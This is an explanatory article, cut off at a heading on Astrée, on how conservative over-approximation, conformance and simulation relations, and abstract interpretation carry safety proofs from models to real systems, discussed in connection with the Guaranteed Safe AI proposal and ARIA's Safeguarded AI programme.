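# Conservative over-approximation: carrying a safety proof from a model to the real world

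## The claim that a cautious model makes a safety proof hold in reality

Conservative over-approximation is a technique from formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish what a program or machine can and cannot do. Nobody can prove a theorem about a physical object directly, so an engineer proves it about a mathematical description of the object and its surroundings, then has to explain why the result should hold for the object itself. Over-approximation is one way to justify that step. The engineer deliberately makes the description too permissive, so that it allows everything the real object could do, along with some things it never would. If nothing the description allows is harmful, then nothing the real object can do is harmful.

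*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to base the safety of advanced AI on this idea, using three components. The world model mathematically describes what can happen in the AI system's surroundings, including as a result of the system's own actions. The safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, inside the world model, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. The certificate may be a proof that the system meets the specification, or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

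In their formal version, a "guaranteed safe" system consists of a policy π (the rule the AI uses to choose actions), a world model m, a specification ψ and a verifier. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The real world does not appear in this definition, so the verifier's guarantee is about m.

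Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing the system instead leaves the same gap between model and reality and makes it harder to see, because a test result also depends on a model of the world, one that nobody has written down. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its makers may infer a failure rate of about one per million miles or less. That inference holds only while the car's surroundings stay the same, and human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

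### A barrier that closes in two to four seconds

Suppose a level crossing has a barrier across the road. When a train approaches, a controller orders the barrier down and holds the train short of the crossing for 7 seconds from that order. The real barrier takes between 2 and 4 seconds to close, depending on the wind, the grease and the state of the motor. The engineer does not know those limits exactly, so she models the closing time as anything from 1 to 6 seconds. She requires that no train enter the crossing while the barrier is open. The model meets this requirement because the barrier is down within 6 seconds and no train enters before 7. The real crossing meets it too, because every closing time of the real barrier lies within the model's range.

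A *behaviour* is one complete course of events over time, such as the order going out at 0 seconds, the barrier being down at 3.1 and the train entering at 7. We can treat a system as the set of its possible behaviours. The real crossing then has one behaviour for each closing time from 2 to 4 seconds, and the model has one for each closing time from 1 to 6. *Containment* means that every behaviour of the real system is also a behaviour of the model, and a model that satisfies containment is an *over-approximation*.

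The engineer has listed the possible closing times without assigning them probabilities. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*, and Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish it from randomness. A random model of the barrier might put a 90% chance on a closing time under 3.5 seconds, and somebody would have to justify the 90%. With a nondeterministic model, she has to justify only the outer limits, and the verifier has to check the requirement for every possibility inside them.

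Her requirement is a *safety property*, meaning that something bad never happens, so that a finite stretch of events is enough to show a violation. (Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more loosely, for any important specification of correct behaviour. The difference matters once one asks which properties carry over from a model to reality.)

An analysis can be sound without being precise. *Soundness* means that whatever the analysis declares safe is safe in the thing analysed. *Precision* is how little the model adds beyond the true behaviours. Suppose the railway wants to shorten the hold to 5 seconds. The model allows a closing time of 5.5 seconds, so the verifier reports a train on an open crossing, although the real barrier would have been down for at least a second by then. Because of this *false alarm*, the railway keeps making trains wait longer than necessary.

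Suppose instead that the engineer timed the barrier on a few mild days and recorded a range of 1 to 3 seconds. With a hold of 3.5 seconds, the proof succeeds. Then on a cold morning the barrier takes 4 seconds to close, and the train arrives half a second before it is down. The range of 1 to 3 seconds predicts a typical closing better than 1 to 6 does, but relying on it lets a train reach the crossing before the barrier is down.

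### What the proponents claim

Dalrymple and colleagues include conservative over-approximation in their definition of a guaranteed safe system. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification, and these effects should be, "if feasible", "conservatively overapproximated". Because of the words "if feasible", a system can satisfy the definition with a model that does not cover everything that can really happen, provided that full coverage was not feasible. The certificate then guarantees less about the real world.

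The paper's rule of thumb is that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the specification for n steps, one should believe that the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If one barrier closing in a thousand falls outside the modelled range, the guarantee over a thousand closings drops to about 37%, and a crossing with fifty trains a day reaches a thousand closings in under three weeks. Keeping the guarantee at 99% over the same thousand closings requires an ε of about one in a hundred thousand. These probabilities are lower bounds, since a closing outside the model need not hurt anybody, but they show how quickly a small doubt about the model weakens a guarantee over many steps.

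The fullest statement of the claim comes from Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She is replying to critics such as Andrew Dickson, who object that any proof will be about a simplified picture of the world and not about the world. Ammann grants this. Her answer is that a model may be vague so long as it is not wrong. Take a model on which the temperature of some system will be less than 50 degrees. It leaves open whether the temperature will be 12 or 49, and it is still true in either case. For a guarantee, she argues, what one needs first is accuracy and not exactness. If the specification is that the system never reaches 60 degrees, "less than 50" settles the matter. (If the specification is that it never reaches 40, the same true statement is useless, which is the barrier's false alarm again.)

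The same reasoning answers critics who say that a formal guarantee would require complete measurements of the relevant part of the world at the outset. Ammann replies that this is true of a deterministic model, which computes one future from one exact starting point, but not of a model that allows a range. The barrier proof, for example, relies on 6 being less than 7 and does not require the temperature of the barrier's motor.

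Dalrymple and colleagues also propose modelling people in a deliberately imprecise way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. Instead, they suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification against every one. Their formal definition allows this because the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. A set with one member is an ordinary probabilistic model, while a large set represents uncertainty that the verifier has to account for.

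One of Ammann's own examples shows where the claim stops applying. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation fitted to data. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann notes that this abstraction has no certified bound on its error, so it is a good approximation that no one has shown to be an over-approximation. The difference hardly matters in table tennis, where an error about the rubber only loses a point, but it is critical in a system where one bad step is a disaster.

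### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if its builders succeeded:

- Level 0: no explicit model. Assumptions about the world sit in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which developers test by checking that it gives enough credence to models people have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
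- Level 3: probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no model at all, because the specification covers every possible world.

Containment appears in this list as a theorem only at Level 4. The authors define a sound abstraction by a condition on single steps. Let f be the real dynamics, g the dynamics of the simplified model, and a the relation that ties each real state to the simplified states that can stand for it. The condition is f∘a ⪯ a∘g, read from left to right. It means that any simplified state you can reach by taking a real step and then simplifying, you can also reach by simplifying first and then taking a step in the model.

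The theorem is about physical law, though, which is itself a description. The authors answer that the best current theories are completely accurate within certain domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. They also concede in a footnote that a perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed because nobody can deduce them from physics alone. Likewise, the barrier's engineer can use mechanics to work out how a motor lowers an arm, but not whether anyone greased this one. Even Level 4 therefore requires some measurement, as well as computing resources that the authors call immense.

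A Level 5 proof seems stronger still because it must hold in every possible world, but that requirement limits what can be proved. The engineer cannot prove that no train meets an open crossing, because in some possible world the barrier never closes. She can prove that the controller never releases a train less than 7 seconds after ordering the barrier down, because that depends only on the controller's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note more generally that without a world model, one can verify relations between inputs and outputs but not between inputs and outcomes.

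They expect builders to mix levels within one system, with strong models for engineered parts such as sensors and weaker ones for the social world. Their grading can be generous. They place hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, at Level 4 or 5, although engineers do not normally derive such models from fundamental physics. Most models that people use for verification probably belong a step lower by their definitions, at the level where confidence comes from expert audit.

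### Where the funded work stands

The main programme behind this research is Safeguarded AI, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, backs with £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, launched it, and Ammann has since taken over as director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. These demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper", where a verifier checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

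The plan has changed a good deal. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explained why ARIA had stopped a competition for a dedicated machine-learning team just before it closed. Frontier models had repeatedly improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would soon exist without it. In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme's thesis (May 2026), Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tooling (modelling languages, proof infrastructure and interfaces for human auditors). She also thinks timely international consensus on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient.

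Ammann still wants the mathematical core of the idea, a common modelling language that can express both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities. The barrier model requires a language that can express Knightian uncertainty because "between 1 and 6 seconds" is a Knightian statement.

ARIA has dropped the large physical trial. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled its planned second round of cyber-physical applications (systems in which software controls physical processes) but let the first-round projects run to their scheduled end. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains work. The new money, £22 million for eight projects, goes to cybersecurity. A further call, on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page,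 is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", which an outside red team will then attack. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, the awards are £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and the next cut-off is 31 October 2026.

A threat model lists what an attacker can and cannot do, and Dalrymple and colleagues count it as a world model. It is easier to make cautious than other kinds, because an engineer can assume the attacker may send any input. But Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting teams to apply, that a proof is only as strong as its specification and "the assumptions beneath it", and that getting these right for a real system remains hard. ARIA says it turned to software because of the speed of AI progress, and it has published nothing to suggest that over-approximation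 failed in the physical projects. Still, the programme ends in late 2027 and will probably yield little evidence by then on whether anyone can build a containing model of a power grid.

### Two premises

Every argument of this kind has the same two premises as the argument about the barrier.

1. The property holds of the model. In every behaviour that the model allows, no train enters an open crossing.
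2. The model contains reality. No closing of the real barrier ever takes less than 1 second or more than 6.

The premise that the model has the safety property is mathematical. For the barrier it reduces to 6 < 7. For a large system it may take a proof too long for anyone to read through, though a small program can check it line by line. Containment, the premise that the model includes everything the real crossing can do, is an empirical claim, and more work on the proof does not make it more likely to be true. A technician with a stopwatch can gather evidence for it, and a seized motor or a car stopped under the arm can show that it is false. Containment is also slightly stronger than the engineer needs, since a barrier that closed in half a second would violate it without endangering anyone. But if she has both premises, the conclusion about the real crossing follows by a proof of only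 a few lines.

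## Why containment carries a proof over, and which properties it carries

Let R be the set of behaviours of the real crossing, M the set that the model allows, and B the set of bad behaviours, those in which a train enters an open crossing. The engineer has proved that M and B have no member in common, and she accepts that R ⊆ M. If some real behaviour were in B, it would also be in M by containment, which contradicts the proof. Hence no real behaviour is in B.

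The argument applies to any requirement that each behaviour passes or fails by itself, so that the system meets the requirement exactly when all its behaviours pass. B does not have to describe a safety property, and it does not matter how she proved the model safe or how much larger M is than R. Some of the things people want from a machine cannot be checked one behaviour at a time, and containment is not enough for those.

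Engineers who build cars and robots use the word *conformance* for any formally defined relation between a model and a real system that lets stated properties carry over. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) includes a draft of a survey of such relations, published a year later as *Model conformance for cyber-physical systems* (2019). The draft recommends choosing the most permissive relation that still carries over the properties of interest, so that many systems satisfy it.

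Its definitions also require the real system to match the model only for inputs that the model covers. If the engineer modelled only closing orders that arrive when the barrier is fully raised, her containment claim does not cover an order that arrives while the arm is still rising after the previous train. For the same reason, a proof passes reliably down a chain of increasingly detailed models only if they all cover the same inputs.

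### Matching the model one step at a time

A crossing that runs for years has behaviours too long and too numerous to compare with the model's one by one, so engineers usually compare single steps. A *simulation relation* pairs states of the real system with states of the model so that:

1. every state in which the real system can start has a partner in which the model can start;
2. if s and m are partners and the real system can step from s to s′, the model can step from m to some partner of s′;
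3. partners agree on everything that the requirement mentions.

One version of the barrier model has a clock that ticks once a second after the order, and its state records the tick and whether the arm is up or down. The arm may come down at any tick from 1 to 6, must be down at tick 6, and stays down once it is down. The real barrier's state also includes the arm's exact angle, the motor's heat, the wind and the grease. A real state and a model state are partners when they agree on the tick and on whether the arm is down. Condition 1 holds because the arm is up in both at tick 0, and condition 3 holds by the definition of partners.

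Condition 2 holds in all three possible cases. If the real arm is still up at the next tick, that tick is 3 at the latest, and the model allows the arm to stay up until tick 5. If the real arm comes down, it does so by tick 2, 3 or 4, and the model allows each of these. An arm that is already down stays down in both the model and the real system.

We show by induction on n that every real run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ has a matching model run m₀, m₁, …, mₙ, in which each mᵢ is a partner of sᵢ. For n = 0 this is condition 1. Suppose it holds for runs of length n, and let the real system take one more step, to sₙ₊₁. Since sₙ and mₙ are partners, by condition 2 the model can step from mₙ to a partner of sₙ₊₁. Adding that step gives a matching run of length n + 1, so the claim holds for every n. If a train entered an open crossing at step n of a real run, then by condition 3 the same would happen at step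 n of the matching model run, which the engineer has proved impossible.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction by the condition f∘a ⪯ a∘g, which is condition 2 in different notation. The condition is useful because the engineer has a much smaller empirical claim to defend, about what the arm can do in the next second rather than about every possible history of the crossing. But she has to defend that claim for every state the barrier can get into, including its state after a night of frost.

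*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) proves a version of the induction for measured data. If the model can reproduce each measured step from one state to the next, it can reproduce the whole measured run, because a state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so the model can restart from there. The lemma assumes that the full state was measured at every step, which for a pendulum means both angle and angular velocity. For many machines the full state can't be measured, which is one reason to want relations that refer only to outputs.

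### Why the transfer of all safety properties requires containment

Containment is enough to carry the proof over, but one particular requirement needs only a weaker condition, because a closing faster than the model allows does not harm the trains.

She cannot do this, though, if she wants every safety property to carry over. The exact result concerns *reachable sets*, which contain every output the system could show at a given moment. For the barrier model, the reachable set is "up" at half a second, "up or down" at 3 seconds, and "down" from 6 seconds on. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, defined *reachset conformance* to mean that the real system's reachable set lies inside the model's at every moment and for every input. Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022), in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*,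 then proved that reachset conformance holds if and only if every safety property carries over from the model to the system, where a safety property is a list of forbidden outputs for each moment.

The subset argument shows that containment carries every such property over. Conversely, suppose every such property carries over. Let the forbidden set at each moment be everything outside the model's reachable set at that moment. The model never enters this set, so by assumption the real system never does either. The real system's reachable set therefore lies inside the model's.

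This choice of forbidden set has a practical use. Suppose a safety officer asks whether a driver who is under the arm when the order goes out has at least a second to get clear. In the model the arm never comes down in less than 1 second, so the verifier returns yes. If the real barrier can close in half a second, that answer is wrong and the arm could hit the driver. Leaving out fast closings was a fault in the model all along, but it had no effect on the trains, so it caused no trouble until someone asked a question that depended on how fast the arm can close.

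### One cautious value and a range of values

People often build caution into a model by choosing a pessimistic number, but a number that is pessimistic for one hazard can be optimistic for another. Road friction is an example. A van braking from speed v stops in about v²/(2μg) metres, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8. From 20 metres per second, that is 23 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.9) and 68 metres on packed snow (μ = 0.3). An engineer who wants to be careful about stopping therefore sets μ to 0.3.

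Now she asks whether the van can roll over in a bend. A rigid van with wheels 1.7 metres apart and a centre of mass 1.2 metres up starts to tip when its sideways acceleration exceeds 0.85/1.2, or about 0.71 g. Tyres cannot supply more sideways acceleration than μg. With μ = 0.3 the van slides before it tips, so the verifier can prove that no steering on a flat road will roll it. On a dry road the tyres supply up to 0.9 g, and the van can roll. The model with μ = 0.3 does not contain the real van's behaviour on a dry road, so the value that was cautious for braking leads to a proof about cornering that is false for the real van. A model that allows every μ from 0.3 to 0.9 covers both braking and cornering.

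Checking only the two ends of the range can also miss a danger in the middle. Suppose a lorry would pass under the barrier's arm between 3 and 4 seconds after the order to lower it. If the arm comes down at 1 second, the driver sees it and stops. If it comes down at 6 seconds, the lorry has gone. If it comes down at 3.5 seconds, it hits the lorry's roof. Checking a single extreme value is enough when the danger only grows, or only shrinks, as the parameter increases, but this has to be proved for each requirement. It holds for the requirement that no train is on the crossing while the barrier is open, because a slower arm is always worse.

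The model must also let the value change within its range if the real value changes. A model that keeps one μ through the whole bend does not contain the behaviour of a van that slides sideways on ice and then grips when it reaches dry tarmac. In their 2016 experiments, Roehm and colleagues fixed the friction coefficient at 0.9 in both car models they compared, so any agreement they found does not extend to snow.

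### Reachable sets, traces and states

Reachset conformance compares the model with the real system one moment at a time, which limits the properties it can carry over. Suppose the real arm hits its rest after 2 seconds, bounces up, and settles at 4 seconds. Between 1 and 6 seconds the model's reachable set contains both "up" and "down", so the bouncing arm never leaves it. But in the model, an arm that has come down always stays down, so the engineer could prove "once down, the arm does not rise until the train has passed", and the real barrier would violate it. This is a safety property in the general sense, since a few seconds of film are enough to show a violation, but it concerns the order of events, which reachable sets do not record.

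In 2016, Roehm and colleagues illustrated the same gap with two simple systems. The real system outputs sine waves of amplitude 0.5, and the model outputs constants from −1 to 1. The real output is always within the model's range, so the system is reachset conformant. But the model cannot produce any of the sine waves, because each of its outputs is constant. A proof that the output stays below 1.2 therefore carries over to the real system, but a proof that it never changes does not.

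*Trace conformance* requires whole traces to match, where a trace is the record of a system's outputs over time. Simulation also requires the states to match at each step. Lützow and colleagues show the difference with one recorded swing of a pendulum. For reachset conformance, each measured angle must lie in the interval that the model allows at that step. For trace conformance, a single run of the model must pass through all the measured angles. For simulation, the model must be able to move from each measured angle and velocity to the next measured pair.

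| Relation | What the model must reproduce | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every output the real system can show at each moment | "The output is never in this set at this time", and some temporal properties stated about the sequence of reachable sets |
| Trace conformance | Every complete course of outputs | Requirements that judge each course of outputs by itself, including ones about order and timing |
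| Simulation | Every course of states and outputs, step by step | The same, plus requirements on internal states and the "in every possible future" part of branching-time logic |
| Bisimulation (simulation in both directions with one relation) | As for simulation, and the real system must reproduce the model | Branching-time requirements in full, including possibilities |

Each relation implies the ones above it, and for deterministic systems with a single starting state the top three coincide. They differ only when a system can do several things from the same starting point, as over-approximation deliberately allows. Rausch and Oehlerking found no published proof that trace conformance carries over properties in linear temporal logic, the standard language for requirements about order, for mixed discrete and continuous systems. The subset argument seems to supply one, since each formula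 in that logic is tested on one trace at a time.

Trace conformance and simulation can differ even when two systems produce the same outputs. In an example from the survey draft, the output is a row of humps, each pointing up or down. One system decides the direction of each hump when the previous one ends, and the other decides half a period earlier. Both produce the same set of traces, yet the early decider cannot simulate the late one, because its state during a hump fixes the direction of the next, while the late decider can still go either way. This difference doesn't affect requirements on the output, but it matters when designing a controller that reads the model's state, because the early decider's state would give the controller the direction of the next hump half a period in advance.

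The stricter relations are also harder to satisfy. Roehm and colleagues complain that demanding trace conformance leads to bloated models that nobody can understand, and the draft survey recommends reachset conformance when the only requirement is to avoid forbidden states. Testing conformance on data also takes more data for the stricter relations, up to complete measurements of the state for simulation. According to the draft survey, even simulation carries over stability (a system's tendency to stay near its resting point after a slight disturbance) only if the simulation relation is itself continuous.

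Another family of relations requires only that every real trace stay within a distance ε of some model trace, after shifts in time of at most τ. The property that carries over is then slightly weaker. If the speed in the model exceeds 10 from second 1 to second 3, the real speed exceeds 10 − ε from second 1 + τ to second 3 − τ. If the engineer had a barrier model whose closing times were right to within half a second, she could conclude from "down by second 6" in the model that the real barrier is down by second 6.5, before the train arrives at second 7. This works only if she has a proven bound on the error, and the table-tennis simulator had none.

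### Clarke, Grumberg and Long's theorem

Computer scientists had the central result well before engineers began to apply it to cars. In *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994), Clarke, Grumberg and Long described how to verify programs with too many states to examine. They build a small abstract model directly from the program's text, without constructing the full model, and check the small one instead. One of their examples was an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states.

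They state requirements in a logic called CTL*, which treats the future as a tree of possible continuations. A formula can describe every continuation ("whatever happens next, the arm comes down") or some continuation ("it is possible to raise the arm again"). They prove that formulas using only the "every" form carry over from the abstract model to the program. If the abstraction is exact, meaning it adds no steps the program could not match, all formulas carry over.

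Dams, Grumberg and Gerth show in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL* that two models satisfy the same "every" formulas of CTL (a simpler relative of CTL*) exactly when each model simulates the other. So simulation is the natural relation for these requirements, just as containment of reachable sets is for forbidden outputs.

In *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, Grumberg distinguishes weak from strong preservation. Under strong preservation, a property holds in the model exactly when it holds in the real system. Under weak preservation, a property that holds in the model also holds in the real system, but not necessarily the reverse. Over-approximation gives weak preservation, so a failed check may be a false alarm. Grumberg's remedy is to refine the abstraction and check again.

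### Possibility, progress and secrecy

"The barrier can close in 1 second" is true of the model, which includes a behaviour where the arm is down at 1 second, but the real arm always takes at least 2. Over-approximation can add behaviours that the real system lacks, so finding a behaviour in the model doesn't show that the real system can do it. If a railway planner relied on this statement and released trains 1.5 seconds after the order to close in an emergency, every train would meet an open crossing.

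Proving that something is possible requires containment in the other direction, meaning a model that allows only behavior the real system can produce. This is often easy to get. For example, one recorded closing of 3 seconds proves that the arm can close in 3 seconds. Mixed requirements, such as "whatever has happened, it is still possible to raise the arm", are difficult because a way out must exist in every situation. Neither direction of containment is enough on its own to carry such a requirement over. Bisimulation does carry it over, but it is very hard to establish between a model and a machine outdoors.

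Progress requirements, such as "after every order the arm eventually comes down", are subtler. The subset argument applies to them, because each complete behaviour passes or fails by itself. But the step-by-step argument has a gap, because condition 2 concerns only the steps that the real system takes. For example, a model with no clock might simply allow the arm to move down bit by bit. A real barrier with a burnt-out motor takes no steps, so it meets condition 2 trivially, but its arm stays up forever. The textbook theorems that the survey draft cites therefore exclude systems with *terminal states*, from which there is no next step.

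Widening the model can also make a progress property fail in the model when it holds in the real system. If the model always lets the arm pause for a moment, it also allows the arm to pause forever, so "eventually" fails in the model although the real arm is fine. Verifiers often deal with this by assuming *fairness*, for example that a step which remains possible will sooner or later happen. That excludes the endless pause, but it is a new claim about the real barrier and needs its own evidence. A deadline is usually better. With the clock in the model, the arm must be down at tick 6, so a dead motor produces a real state that matches no state in the model. The requirement is then "within 6 seconds" instead of "eventually", which is a safety property that a technician can check with a stopwatch.

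Secrecy does not carry over either, for a different reason. Suppose some trains carry cash and the railway does not want people at the crossing to know which. In the model, the arm may take anything from 1 to 6 seconds to close for either kind of train, so a thief who times it learns nothing. The real controller lowers the arm in 2 seconds for cash trains and 4 for the others. Both times are within the model's range, but the thief can now identify every cash train.

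Secrecy cannot be tested on single behaviours, because no closing is revealing by itself. It requires that for each behaviour with a cash train there be another, with an ordinary train, that looks the same from outside. The model has such look-alikes for every closing time, but the real system has fewer behaviours and lacks them. The engineer can instead prove a stricter property that does apply to single behaviours, for instance that a warning lamp goes out exactly 6 seconds after every order and the public can see nothing else. This property carries over to the real system, and it implies that the timing of what people see reveals nothing. A model that allows any delay from 1 to 6 seconds is not precise enough to prove it.

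### The controller's own options

For requirements that each behaviour passes or fails by itself, adding behaviours to the model can make the analysis less precise but never unsound. This changes when someone uses the model to choose the controller's actions.

Suppose the railway asks a program to find the shortest safe hold, and the engineer, to be generous, has given the model a fast mode that the real motor lacks, in which the arm comes down within 1 second of the order. The program will choose that mode, hold the train for 1.5 seconds, and produce a correct proof about the model, but real trains will arrive at an open crossing. Extra options are safe for the wind, the grease and the cars, which belong to the environment, because the verifier checks every option the model allows them. For the controller, the program needs to find only one option that works, and if that option exists only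 in the model, the proof doesn't carry over to the real crossing.

Alur, Henzinger and colleagues handle this in *Alternating Refinement Relations* by treating each step as a move in a game between the components of a system. The resulting version of simulation is called *alternating simulation*. For controller design, it requires that if s (real) and m (model) are partners, then for every action a that the model offers the controller in m, there is an action b that the controller can really take in s, such that every real result of b has a partner among the model's results of a. The real controller must therefore be able to match the model's actions, and the model must be able to match every response of the real environment.

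This condition makes the induction work for strategies. Suppose some strategy keeps the model safe. At each step, the real controller finds the model state partnered with its own, looks up the strategy's action a, and takes the matching action b. Whatever the world then does, the resulting state has a partner that the model also allows after a, so the strategy also supplies an action for the next step. Every real run produced this way matches a run of the model under a safe strategy. A cautious engineer should therefore give the environment too many options and the controller too few. If she leaves a real emergency brake out of the model, at worst trains wait longer than necessary.

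The same applies to the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues. A builder may safely widen the set of outcomes that the model allows for each action, but must not add actions that the AI system does not have.

A verifier can still over-approximate a controller that is already finished. If the analysis of the crossing's software concludes only that the hold is between 6.5 and 8 seconds, the engineer can check the model for every value in that interval, which includes the true value of 7. The model's options for the controller then represent uncertainty about what it will do, and are not alternatives to choose from.

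Under alternating simulation, the real controller may need to know its exact state to find the matching action b. *Feedback refinement relations* are a stricter version that avoids this problem. Every action the model offers must be available unchanged in reality, and the controller needs to know only which model state it is in. Lützow and colleagues list them among the simulation relations that make it possible to construct correct-by-design controllers. For example, a crossing controller with a clock and a switch that signals "arm down" can carry out such a strategy without a thermometer on the motor.

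## Proving containment for programs: abstract interpretation

The barrier's engineer established containment by checking three cases by hand, relying on measurements of the arm. The software that controls the barrier is easier in one way, because the rules of a programming language fix what each instruction does. A mathematical proof can therefore show that a simpler model contains everything the program can do. But a program with a few thousand variables has too many states to check by hand, so a computer has to find the proof. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a general method for writing analysers that find such proofs.

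### Replacing values with intervals

A *concrete state* of a program is a value for every variable, such as x = 3 and y = 7. At a given line the program could be in many concrete states, depending on its inputs and how often its loops have run. An analyser can't list them all, so it keeps a short description that covers them. The simplest kind gives one interval per variable, such as x in [0, 5] and y in [2, 9]. Each description is an *abstract value*, and the descriptions available to an analyser make up its *abstract domain*.

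Two maps relate descriptions to states. *Concretisation*, written γ, takes an abstract value to the set of all concrete states that fit it. If x and y are whole numbers, 48 states fit the description above. *Abstraction*, written α, takes a set of concrete states to the tightest abstract value that covers it. If the program can only be in the two states (x = 0, y = 9) and (x = 5, y = 2), α returns the same pair of intervals, and 46 of the 48 states that fit them never occur. The Cousots require that, for any set of concrete states S and abstract value a, S ⊆ γ(a) holds exactly when α(S) is at least as tight as a. Applying α and then γ to a set of states can therefore add states but never lose one.

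Each instruction also needs an abstract version that works on descriptions. Write f(S) for the states that an instruction can produce from the states in S, and f♯ for its abstract version. The local condition is

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)) for every abstract value a.

In words, if you run the real instruction from every state that fits the old description, all the results must fit the new one. Take the instruction x = x + 1 with x in [0, 5]. The abstract version may return [1, 6], or [0, 100], which is less precise but still sound. It must not return [1, 5], which leaves out 6. This is again condition 2 of a simulation relation, where a state and a description are partners whenever the state fits the description.

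The analyser's designers prove the condition once for each kind of instruction, and it then holds for whole programs. If instruction g follows f, the condition for f gives f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)). Running g from a larger set of states can only add results, so g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f♯(a))), which lies inside γ(g♯(f♯(a))) by the condition for g. Repeating this step covers a sequence of any length. At an "if", the analyser runs each branch from the states that could pass its test, then takes the tightest intervals that cover both outcomes.

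An analysis can lose precision even when every step is sound. Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, give the example of subtracting 0.2·X from X when X lies in [0, 1]. An interval analyser computes [0, 1] − [0, 0.2] and gets [−0.2, 1], but the true range is [0, 0.8]. The analyser's range is too wide because it treats the two occurrences of X as if they could take different values. In this case the loss is easy to avoid by simplifying the expression to 0.8·X before the analysis begins.

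### Loops, widening and two counters

A loop can run any number of times, so the analyser can't simply chain its rounds together. Let F(S) contain the states in which the loop starts, plus every state that one more round can produce from S. The states that occur at the top of the loop form the smallest set with F(S) = S, the *least fixpoint* of F. The analyser looks for a description I such that F♯(I) is at least as tight as I. Then γ(I) contains the starting states and every state that one round can produce from γ(I). By induction, the program is in γ(I) every time it reaches the top of the loop.

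Suppose the crossing's controller counts ten seconds after each order and writes one line per second to a log with room for ten lines. Here x counts the seconds and y counts the lines:

```
x = 0; y = 0;
while (x < 10) { x = x + 1; y = y + 1; }
```

The variable y must never exceed 10, because an eleventh line would overwrite another part of memory. This requirement holds because x and y are always equal at the top of the loop.

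An interval analyser starts with both counters in [0, 0]. After one round both intervals are [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on up to [0, 10]. The test x < 10 then cuts x back to [0, 9], so the next round leaves x at 10 or less and its interval stops growing. But the test does not include y, so the interval for y grows to [0, 11], then [0, 12], and so on without end, although the real loop stops after ten rounds.

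*Widening* forces the analysis to finish by replacing any bound that has grown from one round to the next with infinity. If the analyser widens after the first round, the ranges of both counters become [0, ∞). In the next round, x again ends at 10 or less and y can be anything from 0 up. Both ranges fit inside [0, ∞), so the description is stable. Widening is sound because it only enlarges descriptions, and the analysis terminates because each bound can be replaced only once.

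The analyser now has upper bounds for x of 9 after the test and 10 after the increment. It has none for y, so it gives a false alarm that the log may overflow. A *narrowing* pass runs the loop body once more from the stable description and keeps any tighter result. This gives x an upper bound of 10 at the top of the loop but does nothing for y. No set of intervals could prove this requirement. If a stable description gave y a finite upper bound b, the state x = 0, y = b would fit it, because intervals cannot express that x and y are equal. One round of the loop would then take y to b + 1, outside the bound.

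The remedy is a domain that also keeps an interval for the difference x − y. This difference starts at 0 and stays there because each round adds 1 to both counters, so widening does not change it. After the test x is at most 9, so y is also at most 9, and the increment takes it to at most 10. Nothing else in the program changes y, so the alarm disappears. (Analysing the ten rounds separately would also work here, but not for a flight controller whose main loop runs for hours.) Blanchet and colleagues use the *octagon* domain for this purpose, which records bounds on sums and differences of pairs of variables. Its computation time grows with the cube of the number of variables, whereas the time needed to track arbitrary linear relations grows exponentially.

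### Astrée and the flight-control code

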